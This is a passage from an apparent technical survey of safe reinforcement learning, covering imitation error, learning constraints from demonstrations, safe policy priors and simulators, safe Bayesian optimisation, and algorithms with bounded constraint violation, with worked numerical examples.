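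Imitation errors can be much worse when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even when the system looks harmless and the expert is simple. A deviation of 1 centimetre that doubles at every step exceeds 5 metres after nine steps. The counting argument of Foster and colleagues does not help here, because a clone that steers at 10.01 degrees instead of 10 disagrees with the demonstrator all the time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes the general point that the kind of match Foster and colleagues' proof needs is not feasible for continuous control.

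The exponential growth is a worst case. The walking robot has continuous actions too, and its clone did well. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* also finds that more elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, reduce the compounding. It also finds that demonstrations prevent the compounding if they cover the possible situations widely enough. But if the system is unstable, no method that relies on recorded demonstrations alone can avoid the compounding.

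### Learning the limit instead of the actions

A learner can also use demonstrations to work out which policies are safe, without copying anyone's actions. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drivers who have different destinations and preferences but obey the same limits. The learner doesn't know what the drivers want or what the limits are. It knows a list of features, such as speed and closeness to other cars, and assumes that the cost of a step is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights.

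Suppose two features matter, the number of steps spent close to another car and the number of steps spent above 50 km/h. A driver who turns left averages (4, 1) per episode, and a driver who turns right averages (1, 3). Both are safe. Now consider a policy for going straight on that averages (2.5, 2), halfway between them. Whatever the weights w₁ and w₂ are, its expected cost is

2.5w₁ + 2w₂ = ½(4w₁ + w₂) + ½(w₁ + 3w₂),

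which is the average of the two drivers' costs. Neither cost exceeds the threshold, so their average doesn't either. If the true weights are 0.3 and 0.5, the drivers cost 1.7 and 1.8, and the new policy costs 1.75.

The same argument works for any weighted average of any number of demonstrations. These averages form the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the demonstrated points. With two demonstrations, the hull is the line between them, and a third usually turns it into a triangle. The point (4, 3) lies outside the hull. A policy there would follow other cars as closely as the first driver and speed as often as the second, and its cost would be 2.7. The hull also leaves out (2, 2), where the cost would be only 1.6. Lindner and colleagues prove that a learner that doesn't know the weights and thresholds cannot be certain that a policy outside the hull is safe.

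The CoCoRL algorithm converts the hull into linear constraints, then uses an ordinary constrained learning program to find the policy with the highest reward inside the hull. In the first set of tests, the learner moved around 10 × 10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that had limits on visits. CoCoRL returned safe policies throughout, in results averaged over 100 random seeds. Three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, all produced policies that broke the limits.

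For example, suppose a limit allows each of two actions at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. A reward function that explains this behavior must value both actions equally. Always taking the first action would then earn just as much reward, but it would break the limit.

Lindner and colleagues also simulated a four-way junction. In one test, CoCoRL learned the constraints from cars turning left and right, and then had to go straight on. In another, it learned among very defensive drivers and then had to drive among very aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. The researchers compared it with an imitator that had perfect copies of the demonstrators' policies. The imitator outperformed CoCoRL under familiar conditions, but did much worse on the new task and became unsafe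 among the aggressive drivers.

The guarantee depends on the feature list. If the list omits cyclists, two policies can have identical features and very different costs. When the learner has to estimate the demonstrators' averages from recordings, the guarantee allows the cost to exceed the threshold by a small amount. Halving that amount takes four times as many recordings.

A starting policy poses a further difficulty, because a program usually has to try out policies to find a good one inside the hull. CoCoRL did this in simulation. When its search at the junction found nothing, it fell back on a controller that stands still before the junction, a null action like those discussed in the previous section.

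### Experts use up the slack

The hull cannot create slack either, because every policy in it costs at least as much as the lowest-cost demonstrator's. This is a serious problem if good demonstrators' costs tend to be at the threshold, and there is reason to think they are. Suppose an expert's policy costs 1 and the expert knows of another policy that costs 10 and earns more reward. By following the other policy in one episode out of nine, as in the earlier example of the mixing rule, the expert would raise the expected cost to 2 and earn more reward while staying within the limit. An expert who maximises reward therefore stays strictly below the threshold only if no higher-cost policy earns more reward. Lindner and colleagues likewise expect optimal experts to lie on the boundary of the safe set.

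A perfect clone of such an expert has a cost of exactly 2, so the learner has no allowance left for trying an unknown policy. An imperfect clone with ε = 0.01 may have a cost of 3, in which case the learner would break the limit from the first episode.

People do not maximise reward perfectly, and many probably leave some slack in the constraints out of habit or fear. A courier paid by the delivery may leave less than a parent driving with a child. The driving experiments of Lindner and colleagues cannot show how much slack people leave, because the demonstrators were programs that had optimised a reward under the constraints.

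One reply is to ask for cautious demonstrations. If the operator tells the drivers to behave as though the threshold were 1, even a driver who uses the whole allowance incurs a cost of 1, and a clone with ε = 0.005 incurs at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. This seems the best answer to the slack problem, but it removes some of the appeal of demonstrations, because existing recordings of ordinary driving no longer suffice and the drivers need some idea of what counts as a cost to keep it low.

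Cautious demonstrators also record fewer kinds of situations. A driver who never drifts towards the edge of the road never demonstrates how to come back from it, and a clone's errors compound in those situations. The widely spread demonstrations that help with continuous actions may require someone to go near the edge on purpose. An operator could do that on a closed track, where a mistake would do less harm.

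### Learning from a demonstrator who breaks the limit

Some demonstrators will already exceed the cost limit. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021) use such a policy to guide learning. Their algorithm, SPACE, updates the learner's policy in three steps. It first moves the policy a little way towards higher reward. Then it pulls the policy back to within a certain distance of the demonstrator's, where distance measures how differently the two act. Finally, it moves the policy to the nearest one that satisfies the cost constraint according to the current estimates.

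The permitted distance from the demonstrator's policy starts small. SPACE increases it whenever the cost has gone up or the reward has gone down since the last round, and the increase grows with the square of the gap between the current cost and the threshold. A poor demonstrator therefore loses influence as learning goes on. In a simulated task in which a robot runs in a circle, adjusting the distance this way produced 2.3 times as much reward as keeping it fixed.

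Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on five simulated tasks: two with robots, two with traffic and one with a racing car. The racing car could brake at most five times, and its demonstrator, a policy trained on recordings of a human player, earned very little reward. Compared with other leading methods, SPACE had a tenth as many constraint violations and 40 per cent more reward on average. It was the only method that ended up within the limit on every task.

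SPACE cut violations to a tenth but did not eliminate them. It took at most half as long as competing methods to satisfy the constraints, which implies that its early policies violated them. It therefore cannot replace a strictly safe starting policy in the first real episode, though an engineer could run it in a simulator and use the resulting policy. Its results also lend some support to using cautious demonstrators. On the two robot tasks, a demonstrator with high reward and excessive cost helped more at first, but one with a cost near zero helped more later. Yang and colleagues explain that starting well inside the limit lets the learner exploit a demonstrator safely.

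### Improving on a policy that nobody wrote down

Another line of research, called safe policy improvement, accepts that the clone will be imperfect and uses the recordings to improve it before it runs. "Safe" here means that the new policy is very unlikely to do much worse than the old one. In 2019, Laroche and colleagues proposed SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in each state of the data. If the count is below a minimum, SPIBB keeps the old policy's probability for that action. Otherwise, it can choose the actions that look best in the data. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) notes that this version has a safety proof. A looser version, which may also reduce the probability of rare actions, has no such proof but did better in its inventors' tests.

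SPIBB needs the old policy's probabilities, which are usually unknown when people made the decisions. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) gives dialogue systems, drug tests and crop management as examples. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) lets SPIBB use a clone of the old policy instead. In small environments, the clone's probability for an action in a given state is the fraction of recorded visits to that state in which the demonstrator took that action.

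One experiment tested this on a simulated helicopter that scores up to 10 for getting close to a far corner and −1 for flying too fast. It used 1,000 sets of recordings for each dataset size, and a neural network was trained on each set as a clone of the old policy. Soft-SPIBB is a variant that permits small departures from the old policy even where data are scarce.

| Policy | Average score, 3,000 recorded steps | Better than the demonstrator | Average score, 10,000 recorded steps | Better than the demonstrator |
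|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 2.27 | – | 2.27 | – |
| Clone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
| SPIBB from the clone | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB from the clone | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Soft-SPIBB from the demonstrator's true policy | 2.99 | 99.0% | 3.54 | 100% |

The clone alone almost never matched the demonstrator, so cloning error is a practical problem. Soft-SPIBB made up for this shortfall in nearly every case when it had 10,000 recorded steps, but with 3,000 steps, about a quarter of the results were no better than the demonstrator. That rate is far too high for an operator who wants a failure probability of 0.05.

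The theory requires much more data than the experiments used. Simão and colleagues prove that working from a clone adds an error term that no setting of the algorithm can reduce. The term shrinks as the number of recorded episodes grows, however many steps each contains. For an environment with 50 states and 4 actions, the size they used in another test, and episodes of about ten steps, the term is about 11 after 1,000 recorded episodes, which is more than the maximum cost of an episode in the running example. It falls to 0.5 after about 490,000 episodes.

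SPIBB can improve on the clone only because the data include the reward for every step. An engineer who wanted to lower the clone's cost in the same way would need recordings that include the cost of every step, so somebody would still have to write the cost function.

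## The view that a safe policy can be computed from a prior model

Engineers usually know a good deal about a machine before it first moves. They can weigh a car, measure how well its tyres grip, write equations for its motion and put rough bounds on the equations' error. Control engineers argue that a safe starting policy can be computed from this knowledge. If a policy stays within the limit in every environment that the equations and their error bounds allow, engineers know before the first trial that it will be safe in the real environment, provided the real environment is one of these.

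In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Schiffer and Janson (2024) study a controller that must keep a single quantity, such as a drone's position or a room's temperature, within bounds. They give the learner a range for each constant in the equation of motion and a controller that is safe at the start. They add that if the ranges are too wide, there may be no safe controller.

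Suppose a drone may only use thrusts that are expected to bring it within 1 metre of its target, and a gust has blown it 2 metres away. A thrust of u moves it k·u metres back toward the target, and workshop tests put k between 0.8 and 1.2. A thrust of 1.5 then leaves the drone between 0.2 and 0.8 metres from the target, which is safe for every k in the range. But if k might be as low as 0.3, no single thrust is safe for every possible k. If k is 0.3, the drone needs a thrust of at least 3.3 to get within a metre, but if k is 1.2, that thrust would carry it 2 metres past the target.

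The same kind of calculation gives the claimed cost. Suppose a simulator predicts that a cautious driving policy has a cost of 0.6 per episode with typical tyre grip, and 1 with the worst grip the engineers consider possible. They can then report b = 1, and c₀ ≤ b holds as long as the real grip is within their range. Engineers can also use a simulator to test situations that an incumbent's record doesn't cover. For example, they can switch control of a simulated car travelling at 120 km/h to a controller that has never driven faster than 50 km/h, and repeat the test thousands of times without hurting anyone.

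A perfect simulator would make the starting policy unnecessary because the learner could do all its learning in simulation, as Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) point out in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. They add that such simulators are rare in robotics and driving. The view therefore applies to models that are good enough to find a cautious policy but too crude to find the best one.

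### How SOOPER uses a set of models

SOOPER, the algorithm from Wendl and colleagues that keeps a cautious policy in reserve, is a recent and well-tested version of this approach. It begins with a set of plausible models,

F₀ = { f : |f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ e(s, a) for every state s and action a }.

Here f predicts the next state, μ is the nominal model (such as a simulator), and e is the largest gap between μ and reality that the engineers think possible. If there is no simulator, a program can learn μ and e from recorded data, with e large where there is little data.

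The reserve policy, which Wendl and colleagues call the policy prior, must satisfy the cost constraint under every model in F₀. They also make the stronger formal assumption that, in the real environment, the policy prior incurs no more cost than the best safe policy would from any state, including states the policy prior would never enter by itself.

In most of the simulated experiments, the researchers trained the prior on many randomly varied simulators. They added a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators predicted different next states, so the prior learned to avoid situations where the physics was uncertain.

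SOOPER then needs to know, at each step, whether it can afford the learner's next action. The exact answer would require a search through all the models in the set for the worst one, which is not feasible. SOOPER uses the nominal model instead and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

Q(s, a) = E[ sum over the remaining steps of c + λσ ].

The expectation assumes that the car takes action a now and that the prior drives from then on. σ measures the model's uncertainty at each step, and λ is large enough to make Q an upper bound on the true cost. If G is the cost so far, the learner may take action a only if G + Q(s, a) < τ. (The published version also discounts later costs.)

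Suppose the car has accumulated a cost of 0.5 by step 4. The model predicts a further cost of 0.7 for the learner's next action followed by the prior, and the uncertainty penalty is 0.6. The total of 1.8 is within the limit, so the learner may act. The action adds 0.3, bringing the accumulated cost to 0.8. At step 5 the prediction is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.7. The total of 2.1 exceeds the limit, so the prior takes over. The prior can still finish within the limit because the test at step 4 already included the cost of a handover at step 5.

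This reasoning is exact when each action has a predictable result. With noise, an unlucky step can leave the car in a worse state than the average the test allowed for. For Gaussian noise added to the next state, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode.

After each episode, SOOPER updates its model and plans the next policy in simulation. A simulated episode ends as soon as the test would hand control to the prior, and the learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. The learner therefore gets a higher return by avoiding handovers when it can do better by itself. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. As the uncertainty shrinks, Q falls and more actions pass the test.

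### Results in simulation and on a model car

Wendl and colleagues trained priors under one set of physics and let SOOPER learn under another, on five tasks. In one task, the training simulator ignored the forces between a car's tyres and the ground, while the test simulator included them. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning on all five tasks and earned at least about as much reward as any competing method that stayed within the limit. It did the same for a robot that had to reach goals without entering hazard zones, with a prior trained on 2 million recorded steps instead of in a simulator.

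The researchers then tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled racing car, which received 60 commands per second and had to drive round three tyres to a goal. The prior came from a simulator based on physical equations. By the end of learning, SOOPER reached roughly twice the prior's reward, and the average cost over five repetitions stayed within the limit. They repeated the experiment with a prior trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and the cost again stayed within the limit. But those steps were recorded while the simulator-trained policy drove the car, so this prior also depended on an earlier safe policy.

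In a further test, SOOPER started from three priors that differed in caution and initial reward, and it safely reached near-optimal reward from each. In another, it stayed safe when random disturbances of up to a quarter of the largest possible action disrupted its control, although the priors had been trained without any. All these priors were cautious enough to satisfy the constraint, however. The experiments are therefore good evidence that SOOPER can improve a safe prior without breaking the limit, but they provide little evidence of how often a simulator produces a safe one. The racing car is an encouraging case, though the stakes were low because the worst accident it could have was hitting a tyre.

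### Guides, partial models and backup policies

A program can also make its mistakes harmlessly in a simulator or on a closed track. In *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) train a guide policy, called SaGui, in such a setting. The guide may exceed the cost limit while it trains. It receives no reward for any particular task, only costs and a bonus for moving far from one state to the next, so it learns to explore widely at an acceptable cost.

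A second policy, the student, then learns the real task. The guide collects the first data in the real environment, and the student earns extra reward for acting as the guide would. This extra reward is weighted heavily while the student exceeds the safety limit and lightly afterwards. One guide can serve many students with different tasks. The method "almost completely" prevented violations, which is impressive for a neural network, but some still occurred.

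For SaGui to be safe, the training environment may treat two real situations as the same state only if every action has the same expected future cost in both, whatever policy follows. A delivery robot's destination can usually be left out, because it doesn't affect the cost of a collision. Weather has to be included, because the driving controller discussed earlier had a far higher cost on wet roads than on dry ones. A training track without rain would wrongly treat wet and dry roads as the same state.

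*AlwaysSafe*, by Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), starts from a model of only the safety-relevant part of the environment. Engineers describe how a few features affect the quantity that the safety constraint limits, and the learner finds out everything else by trial. With this model, the learner can compute a conservative policy before the first episode and later switch to more rewarding ones without breaking the constraint. The paper's defence of this assumption is that nobody should deploy a learner without a thorough understanding of what makes it unsafe. This is persuasive for a machine with one dangerous quantity, such as pressure or temperature, but less so on a city street, where almost anything can turn out to matter for safety.

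SAILR, which Wagener, Boots and Cheng proposed in 2021, hands control to a backup policy when the forecast cost of the learner's action exceeds that of letting the backup act by too much. Wendl and colleagues tried it with a hand-written backup that brakes. They halved the size of a simulated robot's target so that finding it took more exploration. SAILR stayed within the limit. Braking was safe for this robot but didn't show the learner where to go, and SAILR learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose prior could already reach the larger target. Two variants that had to learn the task from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

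### When reality lies outside the set

All these guarantees fail if the real environment is not among those that the engineers allowed for. Suppose a damaged propeller reduces the drone's k to 0.6. A thrust of 1.5 now moves it only 0.9 metres and leaves it 1.1 metres from the target. The drone breaks the limit on its first attempt, although the calculation contained no mistake. The engineers could have included k = 0.6 in the range and chosen a thrust of 2, which is safe for everything from 0.6 to 1.2. But each extension of the range leaves fewer safe thrusts, until there are none. (A wrong cost figure does similar damage in the tabular algorithms, as a later section explains.)

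Ignoring the error bounds altogether is clearly worse. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same university as SOOPER, draws several complete models from the set and requires each policy to be safe under all of them. A version that checked only the average model broke the constraint in both simulated tasks and had higher costs on a real racing car, while the full method stayed within the limit.

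Their proof can require one of the sampled models to be very close to reality. They assume that some policy has a slack of at least Δ under every model in the set, and they use part of this slack to cover the difference between reality and the nearest sampled model. For episodes of ten steps, four state variables and a slack of 1, one sample must match the real dynamics everywhere to within 1/200 of the noise's standard deviation. Random draws rarely come that close, so the proof requires a great many samples. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof doesn't apply with so few. SOOPER's practical version also lacks a formal guarantee, because it measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, and networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer.

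A model that excludes reality can nevertheless protect the learner if it errs towards danger. Yang, Zheng and Li state the condition precisely for environments without randomness. Let R(s) measure how urgent the danger is in state s. It is 0 if the learner can avoid a violation forever, and otherwise γᴺ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 and N is the number of steps until the violation happens when the learner chooses its actions as well as possible. The learner remains safe if

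max over s′ in F(s, a) of R(s′) ≥ R(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a,

where F(s, a) is the set of next states that the model allows and f(s, a) is the real one. In words, the worst outcome that the model predicts must be at least as dangerous as what really happens.

Suppose the drone's true k is 1.4, outside the assumed range of 0.8 to 1.2. A thrust of 1.5 carries the drone 0.1 metres past the target. The model allowed for a miss of up to 0.8 metres, so its error does no harm here. But the model also permits a thrust of 2.5, for which it predicts an overshoot of at most 1 metre, and the drone actually overshoots by 1.5 metres. The condition therefore has to hold for every action. Engineers can satisfy it most easily when danger lies in only one direction. For example, they can assume that brakes are weaker and loads heavier than measured. A drone can miss its target on either side,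 so no single assumption about thrust is cautious.

### A safety policy with too little training

Even when the simulator's physics is correct, a policy can also be unsafe if its training covered too few situations. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained a safety policy in simulation, then used it to protect a second policy that was learning to reach goals. The safety policy took over when its networks predicted that a recovery would take too long or come too close to a limit. The two tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a simulated drone, both of which soon fail if the policy does nothing.

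For the cart, the researchers trained four safety policies from different random seeds, for 2 million steps each, and used each in three runs. There were no mistakes in any run with one policy, but more than 25 with the worst. Every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had come too late for it to recover. In a typical failure, the networks' risk estimates differed widely just beforehand, which suggests that their training had included few such situations.

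The differences between the four policies are worrying because all four were trained with the same procedure, so an engineer who had trained only one could not have told from the procedure whether it was the best or the worst. Switching earlier prevented every mistake with the cart, but the cart then reached far fewer of its goals. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest using the networks' disagreement as a further signal to switch, and continuing to train the safety policy during exploration. They also conclude that a trusted safety policy is not enough without a clear understanding of its limits.

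### Safe seeds and the smoothness of the unknown

An error bound for untested actions requires an assumption about how quickly results can change from one action to another. SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015 for tuning machine settings, makes this assumption explicit. It starts from a safe seed, a small set of settings already known to be safe. After each trial, it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts values between measured points, with an error band around them. It then adds the settings that are safe even at the worst value in their error band, so the set grows outwards from the seed.

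The width of the band depends on a number B that the engineer must supply. B is an upper limit on the unknown function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which roughly measures how large and how wiggly the function is. In the version that Vignola and colleagues use, the band extends β standard deviations to either side of the prediction. For a single predicted quantity,

β = B + √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ),

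where γ here measures how much the trials can reveal about the function. With γ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 3.5. An engineer who sets B = 1 gets β = 4.5. If the true norm is 10, β should be 13.5, so the band is a third of the width it needs and the learner may accept unsafe settings as safe.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, identified the norm bound as a central obstacle to using such algorithms in practice. They also found that implementations typically replace the proven width of the band with a rule of thumb, which invalidates the safety guarantee. Their alternative, LoSBO, guarantees safety using a Lipschitz constant instead of the norm bound. This constant limits how steeply the function can rise or fall, and it has a more direct physical meaning. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reproducing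 Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, estimate the norm from data and prove their algorithm safe under further statistical assumptions. Any such estimate has to extrapolate from the settings the learner has already tried.

A Lipschitz constant can be just as hard to choose. SEE, the algorithm of Yang, Zheng and Li, uses one to extrapolate beyond the region it has explored. In a simulated task with a true constant of 1.73, SEE explored the whole safe region when its assumed constant was 1.73 or 1.90. At 2.00, an overestimate of 16 per cent, it stopped after about 1 per cent of the region. An underestimate would remove the safety guarantee. Yang, Zheng and Li advise users to start with a high value and lower it gradually without going below the true one, which is difficult to do without knowing the true value.

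Newer reinforcement learning algorithms have mostly kept the old assumptions. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the learner starts with an initial set of safe policies and a bound on the norm of the dynamics, and says only that the policies could come from a simulator or demonstrations. SOOPER and the sampling method of Vignola and colleagues, published two years later, still assume a known norm bound.

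### Safe policies that the learner cannot reach

Starting knowledge also limits how much a learner can eventually achieve. In the same simulated task, Yang, Zheng and Li varied the region where SEE was given the exact dynamics at the start. With a single point, it explored 0.04 per cent of the safe region, with a small neighbourhood 0.44 per cent, and with a slightly larger one all of it. In a pendulum task, SEE stopped at about 52 per cent under the standard settings, but with a simulated vehicle it reached 96 per cent without any exactly known region. There were no violations, but the researchers had built each initial model around the true dynamics, which guaranteed that the model included them.

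Growth is slow because each new policy has to be close to one that is already safe. ACTSAFE's theoretical version adds a policy π to the safe set if the set contains a policy π′ with

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ τ,

where P is the pessimistic cost and D is the most that the difference between the two policies could add to it. In the running example P(π′) = 1, so D may be at most 1. If the smoothness constants are 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula for D lets the new policy's actions differ from the old one's by only about 0.001 at each step. A seed with a cost of exactly 2 satisfies the paper's assumption, but it leaves no room for D and the set never grows.

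A learner that changes its policy in small steps cannot safely move between two regions of safe policies if unsafe policies separate them. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the right-hand route is shorter. The starting policy passes on the left. Any gradual change of steering from left to right goes through policies that hit the obstacle, so the safe policies form two separate regions. Vignola and colleagues prove only that their final policy is close to the best one in the region connected to the starting set. A smaller safety margin can sometimes join two regions. Yang, Zheng and Li note that a learner could otherwise start again in the second region, but it would need a second safe starting policy there.

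Part of this difficulty comes from running one deterministic policy at a time. In the running example, the mixing rule of S-OPS could send the car right in one episode out of nine from the start, without changing the steering gradually, so a limit on expected cost would not prevent it from trying the right side. But if there is a wall on the right, the car hits it in each of those episodes, and an operator who cannot accept that also needs a starting policy on the right-hand side.

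## The view that no safe policy should be assumed

The fourth view holds that an operator with no existing system that stays within the limit, no cautious demonstrators and no reliable simulator should say so rather than declare some policy safe. A zero-violation algorithm runs its starting policy from the first episode. If that policy is not safe, the learner can break the limit for a long time while its guarantee appears to hold. An algorithm that allows for early violations can at least have a proven upper bound on total violation.

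The usual assumption that some option keeps the risks within limits is also slightly odd. As Gangrade, Gopalan and colleagues (2024) note in *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*, people use constrained learning because they don't understand those risks well. A clinician testing a new drug, for example, may not know whether any dose works without harming the kidneys.

Since zero violation is impossible without prior knowledge, supporters of this view aim for bounded violation, meaning that the total stays below a constant however long learning lasts. The learner incurs this violation once, and other machines in the same environment can then use what it found.

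### A penalty that adjusts itself

Liu and colleagues designed a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for learners without a starting policy. In each episode it runs the policy that maximises

estimated reward − (λ/η) × (estimated cost − τ).

The multiplier λ sets how heavily cost counts, and η is a scaling factor that grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The algorithm then updates the multiplier for the next episode:

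λ ← max(0, λ + estimated cost + ε_k − τ).

The tightening term ε_k effectively lowers the threshold in episode k from τ to τ − ε_k. Suppose τ = 2, λ = 3 and ε_k = 0.3. A policy with an estimated cost of 2.5 raises λ to 3.8, so cost counts for more in the next episode. A policy with an estimated cost of 1.2 lowers λ to 2.5.

Unlike OptPess-LP, OptPess-PrimalDual underestimates costs by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty. Unfamiliar actions therefore appear to have low costs, so the learner tries them. Since λ starts at 0, the first policy ignores cost. The algorithm's pessimism comes entirely from ε_k, which shrinks roughly as √(log k / k).

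The tightening terms keep the total bounded because they add up faster than the errors. Let X be H²√(S³AK) times a slowly growing logarithmic factor, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. Underestimated costs can add about 8X to the total violation, while the tightening terms subtract about 10X. The difference eventually offsets the growth of the multiplier as well.

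The proof needs very large tightening terms. In the problem with two states and two actions from the first section, ε₁ is about 7,000, while the threshold is 2. The tightened threshold stays below zero for about 29 million episodes, so no policy can meet it and λ rises after every episode. During this period, a unit of cost counts hundreds of times as much as a unit of reward, and the learner does little but search for low-cost policies.

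The operator must also give the algorithm a cost that is below the threshold and that some policy is known to attain, though not the policy itself. This is sometimes reasonable. For example, a good record of human driving may show that a cost of 1 is attainable, even if nobody can write down how the drivers do it. But if the drivers react to sounds that the car cannot record, the learner may be unable to attain that cost.

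### Whether a safe episode makes up for an unsafe one

Liu and colleagues measure total violation as

max(0, Σ (C(π_k) − τ)),

where the sum runs over all episodes. An episode below the threshold therefore cancels an equal excess in another. Stradi and colleagues, who reject such cancellation, use

Σ max(0, C(π_k) − τ)

instead. Consider a learner that alternates forever between a policy with a cost of 4 and one with a cost of 0. By the first formula its total violation never exceeds 2. By the second it reaches 1 million after a million episodes, half of which used an unsafe policy.

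OptPess-PrimalDual depends on the first formula because its later policies must run below the threshold to make up for the early ones. Counting this way is sensible when only the total matters, as with a factory's annual emissions quota, but it is wrong for injuries.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, also let costs from different episodes offset each other. Their algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it ran while learning, in which the later policies offset the early unsafe ones. The "zero violation" they promise means that this mixture has an expected cost within the threshold, and does not cover the episodes run during learning.

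### Finding a starting policy from nothing

Two other algorithms count every violation in full and need less prior knowledge. CV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, and CSTRL-US, by Li and colleagues, assume only that a strictly safe policy exists. Each first searches for such a policy, breaking the limit if necessary, and then passes it to a zero-violation method.

The search works as a game between two programs, a policy learner and a constraint chooser. Suppose a car has one cost for endangering pedestrians and another for holding up traffic, each with a threshold of 2. Driving boldly has a danger cost of 3 and a delay cost of 0. Waiting at every junction has a danger cost of 0 and a delay cost of 3. Each policy exceeds one threshold, so both are unsafe.

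At the start of each episode, the constraint chooser divides a weight of 1 between the two constraints. The policy learner then picks a policy to keep the weighted cost low. After the episode, the chooser measures how much slack was left in each constraint, and over time it moves weight towards the one with the least slack. If the car has been taking risks, weight moves to the danger constraint and the learner's policies wait more. Delays then build up, and weight moves back to the delay constraint.

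Over many episodes, the car drives boldly about half the time. It averages 1.5 in both danger and delay, which leaves a slack of 0.5 in each, even though every episode broke one of the limits. If these are the only two policies, 0.5 is also the Slater margin ρ, because no mixture of them leaves more slack in both constraints at once.

After every episode CSTRL-US adds up the observed slack in each constraint and takes the smaller total. The search stops after t episodes if this total is at least

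M√t, with M roughly H²S√A + H√n,

where n is the number of constraints. (The exact formula also has a constant and a logarithm.) The right-hand side allows for everything that bad luck and the two programs' own learning errors could have contributed. If the programs play well, the slack total grows by about ρ per episode, while M√t grows more and more slowly. The two meet when ρt = M√t, that is, at t = (M/ρ)².

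The algorithm now builds its starting policy from the policies it has already run. At the start of an episode, it picks one of them uniformly at random and follows it for all H steps. The expected cost of this mixture is the average of the past policies' expected costs, so the mixture can be safe even if none of those policies is.

To get the claimed cost, CSTRL-US takes the average observed slack in the tightest constraint and subtracts an allowance for chance. After five million episodes with one constraint, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 0.08. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the result is at least ρ/2 and at most the mixture's true slack. With τ = 2 and ρ = 1, the learner would therefore start the second phase with a claimed cost b of at most 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. From then on it uses the same kind of mixing rule as S-OPS, and every policy it runs is safe with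 high probability.

However, the new starting policy is safe only on average. It is a random mixture of policies from the search, including the first one, which was chosen before the learner knew anything. Whenever that policy is drawn, the car follows it for the whole episode, and that episode may be unsafe.

The search can also have an advantage over a starting policy that somebody supplies. A supplied policy may have very little slack, while the one from the search has at least half of the largest slack possible. Stradi and colleagues point out that the long-run regret bound of CV-OPS can be smaller than that of S-OPS for this reason. (A later section describes how a learner with a known safe policy can increase its slack without violations.)

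### How large the constant is

"Constant" means only that the figure does not depend on how long learning lasts. For an environment with S = 10 states and A = 5 actions, episodes of H = 10 steps and ρ = 1, the search of CSTRL-US takes on the order of

H⁴S²A/ρ² = 10,000 × 100 × 5 = 5 million episodes,

before constants and logarithms. At one episode a minute, a single car would need nine and a half years, and a fleet of a thousand would need three and a half days.

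The stopping test cannot pass much before t = (M/ρ)², even if the learner finds the safest policy on its first try, because the average slack cannot exceed ρ except by chance. Only a sharper proof about the two programs, one that justifies a smaller M, can shorten the search.

Li and colleagues bound the total violation by H times the length of the search, which is 50 million here. That bound doesn't help an operator who plans a million episodes, because the search would still be running when they ended. With a threshold of 2, no episode can exceed the threshold by more than 8, so the total violation over a million episodes could not pass 8 million anyway.

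An algorithm without a constant bound may still do better for a long time. Stradi and colleagues also present SV-OPS, which runs S-OPS's candidate policies without mixing in a safe one. Its total violation in this example, again ignoring constants and logarithms, grows roughly as 2,236√K, which stays below 50 million until about 500 million episodes.

The bound for CV-OPS is worse. The length of its search depends on 1/ρ⁴ and on the fourth power of a sum of several terms. With ρ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the terms that don't depend on the number of states or actions already give more than nine billion episodes. Stradi and colleagues mention that a learning program with a slightly better regret bound would reduce the fourth powers to squares.

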